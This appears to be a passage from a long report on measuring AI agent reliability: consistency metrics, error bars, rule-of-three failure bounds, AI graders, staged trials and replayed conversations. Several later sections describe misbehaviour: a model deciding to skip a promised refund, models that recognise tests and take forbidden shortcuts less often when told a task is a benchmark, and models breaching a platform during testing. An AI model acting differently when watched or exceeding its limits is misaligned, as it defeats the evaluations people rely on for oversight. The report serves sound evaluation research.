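Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 refund tasks. The steady agent completes the same 70 every time and fails the other 30, while the erratic agent has a 70% chance of completing each task. Their scores on a single run will be similar.

Consider two agents that each average 70% on a set of 100 tasks. The steady agent completes the same 70 tasks on every run, while the erratic agent has a 70% chance of completing any given task on each run. The erratic agent's chance of completing a given task five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or 0.168, so it does this on only about 17 tasks. Evaluators call the share of tasks completed in every one of k runs pass^k, and the share completed at least once pass@k. The erratic agent's pass@5 is 99.8%, so reporting that figure alone would hide its inconsistency.

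*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, a task it completes in half its runs scores 0, and a task it completes in four of five runs scores 0.36.

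The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent should score 0.16. With only five runs per task, though, the erratic agent will average about 0.33, because small numbers of runs often come out more one-sided than the true odds. Engineers should therefore compare agents only on the same number of runs. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the metric's original formula, since corrected, gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes in five scored no better than an even split. Four readers independently spotted the mistake.

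Consistency affects what the retailer can do about failures. The engineers can list the steady agent's 30 failures and look for a pattern. If all 30 involve orders with two discounts, the retailer can send those orders to an employee and leave the rest to the agent. This doesn't work for the erratic agent, because the requests it failed on Monday don't help predict which ones it will fail on Tuesday.

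Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that mitigations can be targeted at failures on a fixed set of tasks, but not at unpredictable failures. Repetition can still reduce random failures. If the erratic agent decides each request five times before any money moves, and the software takes the majority decision, that decision will be right 84% of the time instead of 70%. If the software acts only on unanimous decisions, the agent will settle about 17% of requests, get roughly one in 70 of those wrong, and leave the rest to the staff.

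Voting costs five times as much, and it works this well only if the errors in different runs are independent. It doesn't help the steady agent, which would make the same mistake in all five runs. A better average also doesn't fully solve the problem for the unlucky customer. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund on three attempts out of five, and note that treating identical customers differently could expose the airline to legal liability.

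### The error bar

A score of 70% on 100 tasks is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on the number of tasks. If the tasks are independent, p is the score and n is the number of tasks, then for a single run:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, here about 9 points either way. The agent's success rate on tasks like these could plausibly be from 61% to 79%.

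Test tasks are often less independent than this assumes. Suppose the engineers wrote 20 templates, such as a late parcel or a broken kettle, and made five variants of each by changing names and amounts. An agent that mishandles one late parcel will probably mishandle the others. If m is the number of variants per template and r is the correlation between results within a template:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) × √(1 + (m − 1)r) ≈ 0.046 × √(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.079

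The margin is now about 16 points, and the 100 tasks provide only as much evidence as about 33 independent ones. Kaplan had the same problem with two sets of 30 questions, each question written in six ways, and so counted each set as 30 units of evidence instead of 180.

Measuring the difference between two agents on the same tasks can be more precise than measuring either agent's success rate. Suppose one agent completes 70 of 100 tasks and another completes 76. If the agents attempted different tasks, the 6-point gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points. If they attempted the same tasks and got different results on only 10 of them, the margin would be about 6 points, because the tasks that both passed or both failed add no noise.

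### Accuracy on these questions or on similar ones

The engineers also have to decide whether 70% describes the agent's performance on these 100 tasks or on refund requests in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. It reports that some common ways of computing scores produce invalid estimates of uncertainty.

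To see why the distinction matters, split the variance of a single result into two parts. Let B be the part that comes from some tasks being harder than others for this agent, and W the part that comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same task. With n independent tasks and k runs of each:

standard error for these tasks = √(W / (nk))

standard error for similar tasks = √(B / n + W / (nk))

Both agents have a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is all B for the steady agent and all W for the erratic agent.

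| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 70% | about 17% |
| Margin after five runs, for these 100 tasks | 0 points | about 4 points |
| Margin after five runs, for similar tasks | about 9 points | about 4 points |

The steady agent's score on these tasks is exact, since another run would give the same result. But running it a thousand times would not reduce the 9-point margin of error for similar tasks, because that margin comes from testing only 100 tasks. The insurer is covering future customers, so it needs the 9-point margin. *New Report*, NIST's explanation of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who confuses the two may pay extra for a model that is better only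 on the benchmark.

The NIST researchers recommend estimating the parts with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, if q is the chance that an AI model answers a particular question correctly, then:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + d

Here a is the AI model's ability and d is the easiness of the question. The statistical model treats each question as a random draw from a larger population. If an AI model has a 70% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, its chance drops to 46% when d is 1 lower and rises to 86% when d is 1 higher. Fitting many results together can separate the effect of hard questions from that of inconsistent answers.

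NIST applied this approach to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. A group of the models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, but their performance varied in ways that the averages don't show. The models answered each question more consistently on word problems about simple tables than on problems about whether logical arguments are valid, but their success on the table problems varied more from question to question.

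This approach often gives narrower error bars than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions. It also cannot make the questions representative. "Similar" means drawn from the same population, so if the engineers' invented customers are more honest than real ones, the interval will be correct for a population that the retailer does not serve.

### Why reported errors are too small

When evaluations report error bars, these usually cover only the choice of questions or repeated runs at the same settings. They leave out variation from using a different wording or a different judge. Messing included these sources in two applications, rating the safety of answers and labelling political ideology, and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. If the refund test had the same fault, its 9-point margin of error should be between 19 and 30 points.

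The usual formula understates the margin of error by more when the test is larger. Suppose the choice of wording moves the refund agent's score with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the engineers use one wording throughout. With 100 tasks, the formula gives a margin of 9 points, and the true margin is about 11. With 10,000 tasks, the formula gives 0.9 points, but the true margin is still about 6, because adding tasks in the same wording doesn't average out that wording's effect. Spreading the 10,000 tasks over nine wordings would reduce the true margin to about 2 points.

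Messing therefore recommends a small pilot that varies the wording, the judge and the questions to find which matters most before spending the full budget. On the safety benchmark, going from one judge and one wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut the error by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These figures come from a small set of prompts, and other tests may be more sensitive to wording or less sensitive to the judge.

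Repeating questions was also inefficient in Messing's MMLU test. Asking each question three times left an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget for new questions first and then new wordings. Repeats do little to make an average more accurate, but they are necessary for measuring consistency, which is why Rabanser and colleagues want evaluators to run every task several times.

A retailer that wants to measure both its agent's average performance and its consistency can divide its budget between them. Suppose it can afford 1,000 runs, and half of the variance in the agent's results comes from inconsistency on the same request. Running 1,000 different requests once each gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on average performance, and running 200 requests five times each gives about 5. Running 800 requests once and another 40 five times would keep most of the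 precision and still show roughly how erratic the agent is.

A simple check is what Kaplan calls a null test. The evaluator takes two independent samples from the same unchanged model and compares them as if they came from two different models. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent change is only noise. If the two samples differ by 4 points, a rival model's 3-point lead is not a reason to switch.

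### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton made the largest attempt to measure inconsistent performance in agents. Their first version covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and the final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, including refunds. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24, so the Princeton team used only the rest.

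The researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | Five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool faults, changes of data format and rewording | Faults with a probability of 20%, altered tools, five paraphrases of each task |
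| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them | The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations | An AI judge checked the record of each task against a list of rules |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. If the erratic agent reports 70% confidence on every request, it is perfectly calibrated, since it is right 70% of the time. But it has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong, so an employee cannot use that confidence to decide which requests to check. On the Princeton tracker, the most accurate of the 15 agents scores 0.80 for calibration but only 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

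The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average can conceal rare disasters. Safety is scored separately as 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations. An agent that breaks the rules on 5% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, therefore still scores 0.975, so an insurer would want to see the violation rate itself. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

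Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy over the 24 months of releases. Agents often failed tasks that they had completed on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. When tools failed, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Some had more trouble when tasks were reworded, and the share of accuracy agents kept ranged from 76% to 96%. At 76%, an agent that normally completes 70% of tasks would complete about 53%.

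The overall score makes progress look somewhat slower than it was. Robustness makes up a third of the average and had little room to rise, because every agent already scored at least 0.84 on it. Agents can also score well on outcome consistency by failing a task every time. The least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 on this measure. The study used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and relied on an AI judge to assess safety. Its figures are more useful for identifying kinds of failure to look for than for judging how reliable any particular product is.

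### Whether better models will solve the problem

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency still needs separate tests because current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and two imperfect agents with the same score can fail in very different ways. They accept that better models might make these tests unnecessary, since an agent that is always right is also consistent.

Their data partly support both sides. The four most accurate agents on the tracker also have the highest outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87, while ten of the other eleven score between 0.55 and 0.73. But the final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that accuracy had jumped while reliability had improved much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Results also depend heavily on the task. Princeton University's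 *Agent*, the tracker's page for GPT-5.5, lists its consistency as 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

A more recent Google benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get every variant in a family right on repeated tries, the same five averaged 86%. The best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

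These numbers are better than they look. If each of the four variants gets four tries, a model needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would pass only 61% of the time. The top models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in particular questions, like the steady agent's. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers across the models tested, so engineers could start by investigating that.

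The exam also exaggerates how often models fail at simple things, because its designers started only from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The stronger models were clearly more dependable. The gap between passing a family at least once and passing it every time was 7.6 points for the best model and 80.1 for the worst. Smaller models scored better on consistency in the Princeton study, but an agent could score well there by failing every time, whereas Kelly and colleagues count only correct answers.

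Better models are therefore reducing the problem, but Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates still add up when an agent takes several steps in a row. If the refund agent has a 97% chance of getting each of four steps right, and the errors are independent, it will complete only 89% of refunds without a mistake. More computing time will not necessarily help. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved results much less on visual questions than on text, so a retailer whose customers send photographs of broken kettles may do better to have an employee check them.

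## How many tests a low failure rate requires

Suppose the retailer and its insurer agree that "very few" means fewer than one unauthorised payment in 10,000 tasks. The engineers improve the agent, run their 500 requests again and find no unauthorised payments. This is encouraging, but 500 requests are far too few to show that the agent meets the agreed limit.

### The rule of three

If the agent makes an unauthorised payment on a share p of tasks, its chance of getting through n independent tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails once in 200 tasks, for example, still has an 8% chance of passing all 500. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, the engineers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

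(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 500 clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6%, or one in 167. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests.

| Permitted failure rate | Clean tests needed | Clean tests needed if the grader misses a fifth of failures | Permitted failures a day at a million tasks a day |
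|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3.75 million | 1 |

A limit of one failure in 10,000 allows ten unauthorised payments a year at the retailer, which handles 100,000 requests a year. It allows 100 a day at a company that runs a million tasks a day.

The agent's true failure rate must also be well below the insurer's limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is one in 20,000 tasks, half that limit, the agent has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The agent can still pass with one failure, but that failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineers should plan for about 47,000 tests if they want to allow for one.

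The engineers could run fewer tests by skipping the legitimate requests, because only requests outside the refund policy can lead to an unauthorised payment. These make up 4% of the retailer's real requests, so the engineers would run the 1,200 that 30,000 typical requests would contain. But the result then depends on the 4% figure. If the share of out-of-policy requests rises to 20%, the same 1,200 tests without a failure support a limit of only one in 2,000.

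### What the rule assumes

The rule of three holds if the tests are independent, drawn from real use and graded correctly, and if the system does not change. All of these assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI.

Variants of one request are not independent tests. If the engineers write 300 requests and have a model make 100 variants of each, the 30,000 tests could be equivalent to as few as 300 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would then be 1% instead of 0.01%.

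The test requests also have to resemble what customers send, in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another. A system that handled British customers' requests without failure in March may still fail during the Christmas rush.

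The system also has to stay the same. Kaplan points out that providers update models without changing their names, and an update can mean that testing has to start over.

### Grading with an imperfect AI judge

The engineers can check many payments against the order record. Other payments depend on what the customer wrote or photographed, and reading 30,000 conversations takes a long time, so the engineers will probably want an AI grader. If the grader misses a fifth of failures, they will detect failures at a rate of only 0.8p. The upper limit on p then becomes 3/(0.8n), so they need 37,500 clean tests instead of 30,000.

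This calculation assumes the engineers know that the grader misses a fifth of failures. They could estimate that share by planting 100 unauthorised payments and counting how many the grader catches. If it catches 80, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, and they would need about 42,000 clean tests to allow for that. They would need even more if the planted failures are easier to spot than real ones.

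Graders also raise false alarms. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a method that accounts for both mistakes. People label a small set of answers, the grader marks the same set, and the comparison gives two rates: TPR, the share of real failures that the grader flags, and FPR, the share of good answers that it flags wrongly. If α is the permitted failure rate, an agent exactly at the limit should have this share of its answers flagged:

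α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The grader then marks a much larger set. The agent passes only if the share the grader flags is far enough below α′ to allow for chance and for the uncertainty in TPR and FPR.

Suppose the permitted failure rate is 10%, and the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. Then α′, the share of answers the grader would flag if the agent failed at exactly the permitted rate, is 8.9%. With 500 human labels, 50 of them failures, and 10,000 answers marked by the grader, the agent passes if the grader flags fewer than about 7.6%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 8.4%. With the 500 human labels alone, the agent would pass only if fewer than about 7.8% of the answers were failures, so the grader helps a little. Feng and colleagues show that if the grader is poor enough, the human labels do better on their own.

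The method stops working when the limit is one failure in 10,000. The same grader would flag 1% of a perfect agent's answers and 1.0079% of those of an agent at the limit. If the engineers estimate the false-alarm rate from 1,000 good answers, its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, 40 times the difference they are trying to detect. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. It would be better to have people review every answer the grader flags, about 375 in 37,500 tests. This removes the false alarms, so the engineers only have to allow for the misses.

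*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a grader that searches the web for evidence when its confidence is low, and passes the case to a person if its confidence stays low. The method uses a set of answers with known grades to limit, with high confidence, the grader's error rate on the cases it decides. This is useful for ordinary accuracy, but a low error rate doesn't show that the grader can detect rare failures. If one in 10,000 of an agent's payments were wrong, a grader that approved every payment would have an error rate of only one in 10,000 while missing every failure.

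### When people look for failures

The most serious problem is that some customers will search for inputs that make the agent fail. Suppose one request in 100,000 happens to contain wording that makes the agent pay regardless of the policy. The agent meets the agreed limit and will probably pass 30,000 random tests. If someone then posts the wording on a forum and one request in 100 copies it, the failure rate rises to 1%, a hundred times the limit, although nobody has changed the agent.

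Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, also notes that a hostile prompt can make an unlikely failure probable in clinical software. The rule of three bounds the average failure rate over the kind of requests the engineers sampled, so the bound does not apply to prompts chosen by an attacker.

Hiring specialists to attack the agent is worthwhile, but their attempts don't count towards the 30,000. Even if 30,000 of their attacks fail, the agent's failure rate against the next attacker may not be below one in 10,000, because that attacker may use a method the specialists never considered.

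### The older argument from software engineering

Software engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce a failure.

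The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a critical system has one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the total risk is higher.

Reaching a very low failure rate by fixing faults as they appear also takes too much testing. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and extended the trend. They estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

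Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an observer knows only that a program has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is 50%. By the same reasoning, an insurer who knew only that the refund agent had passed 30,000 realistic tests would give it about a 23% chance of handling the next 100,000 requests, a year's work, without an unauthorised payment. The insurer would need some other reason to trust the agent to justify a higher estimate.

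A refund agent is easier to test than an aircraft, because engineers can run thousands of copies at once and each request takes minutes at most. Thirty thousand tests are practical, and three million may be. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but argue that the main doubt then concerns the simulation and the grader. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that later writers attributed to them. How low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

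### What certified industries add

Certified industries rely on other evidence as well as tests, but that evidence also has gaps. The civil aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini examined set no numerical limit for software errors because its writers had no method they trusted to measure them. The writers asked for good practice and documentation instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

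Evidence from a system's design can supplement testing. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers must build a critical system with few interacting parts, so that it is simple enough to verify mathematically. This could work for the retailer's payment tool, which is ordinary software, but it offers little for the model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training rather than by engineers.

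Another is redundancy, where several components do the same job and the system can survive the failure of one. If two models each approve one bad request in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve one in 10,000. But if the second model approves half of the bad requests the first approves, both will approve one in 200. Separately written programs have this problem too. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

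Industries also limit how much they rely on software. Under British nuclear power guidelines, engineers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

Finally, operating records can provide evidence of reliability. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A long record supports a new product only if it closely resembles the old one. Even then, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will fall short.

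### Counting miles

Waymo's driverless taxis are an example of a good operating record. They run in several American cities, and the company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common. The company adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive, and the injury figures for unreported crashes.

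A fleet with many total miles may still have too few in one city to show that it crashes less often than human drivers there. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta data alone don't show that the cars are safer on this measure. In Austin, they had none in 21.1 million miles, which puts the upper limit at 0.14, just below the human rate there of 0.17.

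*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis of about 50 million earlier miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the overall result. The institute counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer than for human drivers. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

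These records support a claim about average crash rates on the kinds of roads where the cars have driven. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' restriction to urban roads mapped in advance. Rarer outcomes require more miles. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show that they did better. Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough to release based on a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence, rather than on this record.

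A retailer could count its agent's tasks as carefully as Waymo counts miles, but it would have more trouble counting failures. A crash that sets off an airbag is hard to miss, but a customer who tricks the agent into giving a refund is unlikely to report it.

### Limiting what a failure can do

The agent doesn't need such a low failure rate if something else stops its mistakes. Suppose a separate check blocks at least 90% of unauthorised payments before the money leaves. The agent itself can then fail once in 1,000 tasks, which takes 3,000 clean tests to show. If the check catches all of 29 planted unauthorised payments, the engineers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90%. To be 95% confident in both results together, they need about 3,700 clean tests and 36 planted payments, still far fewer than 30,000.

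This reduction in testing depends on the check catching the payments that the agent gets wrong. A second AI model may approve a refund based on the same lie about a broken kettle. A simple rule that blocks a second refund on the same order is more dependable, because engineers can inspect the code. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in simple, separate subsystems for this reason. Zhou proposes separate tests for the guardrails, the software that directs the model, and the whole application.

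The retailer can also start with a low cap on each refund and have employees review every payment. At 100,000 requests a year, it would have 30,000 reviewed tasks after about 110 days. With a £20 cap, ten unauthorised payments a year would cost at most £200, although the agent would fail just as often. If the reviewers found a sudden rise in bad payments, they could switch the agent off before a trick spread widely.

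This works because the retailer can tolerate a few small losses while it learns. It is much less useful to the insurer, which is worried about dangerous help. A filter may block many dangerous answers, but nobody can take back instructions a user has already read.

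## Checking whether behaviour under test matches behaviour in use

A cap on refunds limits the retailer's losses if its agent behaves worse with customers than it did in testing, but the insurer also wants to know how likely that is. A test has external validity if its result holds in real use. A test with construct validity can still lack external validity. For example, it can count unauthorised payments correctly and still give the wrong rate if its invented customers are unlike the real ones. The evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe is largely a lack of external validity.

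### How tests differ from use

The mix of requests is the easiest difference between test and use to measure. In the engineers' first run, the agent wrongly paid 5 of the 100 requests outside the refund policy. Suppose 10 of those 100 came with a photograph, and the agent wrongly paid 2 of the 10 and 3 of the other 90. If the retailer's logs show that 40% of real out-of-policy requests include a photograph, the expected rate of wrong payments is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 3.3%, or 10%, twice the rate in the test. The 20% comes from only ten requests, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the engineers should test more requests with photographs before they rely on the new figure.

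This correction covers only the differences that the engineers think to count. To find others, they can mix 100 test requests with 100 real ones and ask an employee who has seen neither set to sort them. If the employee gets about half right, the two sets look alike. An employee who gets 90% right can probably explain how they recognised the test requests, for example because the customers in them always quote their order number.

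Customers also word their requests differently from the engineers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used questions written by people to test whether 17 text models and 6 speech models would disclose that they were AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. UK AISI also found that people's questions were far more varied than machine-written ones. If the retailer uses a model to write its test requests, the results may be misleading for every agent it tries.

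Tests with tidy requests usually end with the agent's answer, but a real customer may ask about two parcels at once and write again three days later. Anthropic describes a simulated vending business in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then reasoned that it could skip the payment. A test that ended with the promise would have recorded a success. The engineers can count such complications in a sample of logs, include them in the test at the same rate, and check the payment record rather than the agent's reply.

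Short test sessions miss failures that take time to appear. If each message from a pleading customer has an independent 1% chance of persuading the agent, the agent fails in about 3% of conversations with three customer messages and 26% of those with thirty. The engineers can compare failure rates in short and long conversations, and extend the test to include conversations as long as the longest in the logs.

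Tests that leave out a system's tools can also miss some of its behaviour. When Anthropic let a testing agent give Opus 4.6 a simulated desktop with ordinary office software, Anthropic found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. The retailer can check each tool's effect by running the same requests with and without it, using a copy of the payment system.

Finally, people who play customers in a test tend to accept a refusal because they have nothing to gain by arguing. The retailer could recruit people who did not build the agent and pay them a small reward for every refund they get that the policy forbids. As with hired attackers, it should keep these results separate from the failure rate for ordinary customers.

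### Staged trials and open-world evaluations

The retailer can check all these differences at once by running a staged trial, in which it gradually relaxes its refund cap and its review of payments. Before each stage, the engineers write down the failure rate they expect, so they can't explain away a bad result.

Suppose the engineers expect the agent to wrongly approve 5% of out-of-policy requests, as it did in the test. In about five weeks, the retailer receives 10,000 requests. Of these, 400 are outside the policy, and the agent wrongly approves 36 of them, or 9%. The 4-point gap could be due to chance, because the test had only 100 out-of-policy requests, which gives the gap a margin of error of about 5 points. If the test had included 1,000, the margin would be about 3 points, and the engineers could conclude that the test had been too easy.

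Developers also use limited trials. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents. It then built tests from the failures it had seen, and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use.

An open-world evaluation gives an agent a long, real task with few restrictions, such as running a small shop's returns desk for a month. People then read the full record of what it did, which can expose problems nobody thought to test for. But few evaluators have the resources to run many such tasks, and a failure rate as high as 14% is still plausible after 20 tasks without a failure. Another evaluator can't repeat the same month with the same customers. Test conditions may not be safe either. Axios reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing in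 July 2026.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get some of this realism before release by replaying old conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking a conversation with an existing model, deleting the last reply and having the new model write another. An AI grader looks for bad behaviour in the new replies, and OpenAI uses the count to forecast how often that behaviour will occur after release. OpenAI then repeats the count after release to check the forecast.

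OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The median forecast of a behaviour's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that, for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts got 7 right.

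The method still makes large errors. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times. That error arose mostly because the replay did not fully reproduce the real product.

The retailer could replay its own customers' conversations in the same way, using a copy of the payment tool. Its forecasts may not be as accurate as OpenAI's, because the study left out business traffic and conversations with attachments, such as photographs of broken kettles. OpenAI also replayed only the next reply in each conversation. A dishonest customer who was refused would probably try another story, which an old log cannot contain.

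### Whether a model can recognise a test

Even a carefully built test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. This raises three separate questions: whether a model can tell that it is being tested, whether it behaves differently as a result, and whether an outsider can detect the difference.

Many models can tell, to some extent, whether they are being tested. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations, one real and one from a test, the model picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 labelled almost all of OpenAI's standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, OpenAI found. Replaying conversations therefore seems to remove most of the clues that a model is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese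 models went from having almost no ability to recognise tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

Some of this apparent ability is only sensitivity to format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 models with downloadable weights. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. But when the researchers put real requests into benchmark format and test requests into casual language, several models that had been good at spotting tests fell to about chance, because they had mostly learned what benchmarks look like.

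### Whether it changes what the model does

There is good evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened an internal signal in Opus 4.6 associated with being tested. Bad behaviour increased moderately, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. This is more convincing than evidence from rewording a test, because the test itself stayed the same.

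A newer model showed a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

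Other work from 2026 found little effect. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added remarks about being tested to the written reasoning of several open models, or removed them. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed the models' answers only slightly, if at all. A model that writes "this may be a test" may therefore behave much as it would have otherwise. Kaplan also found that harmful training changed behaviour no less on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, though only in two small models.

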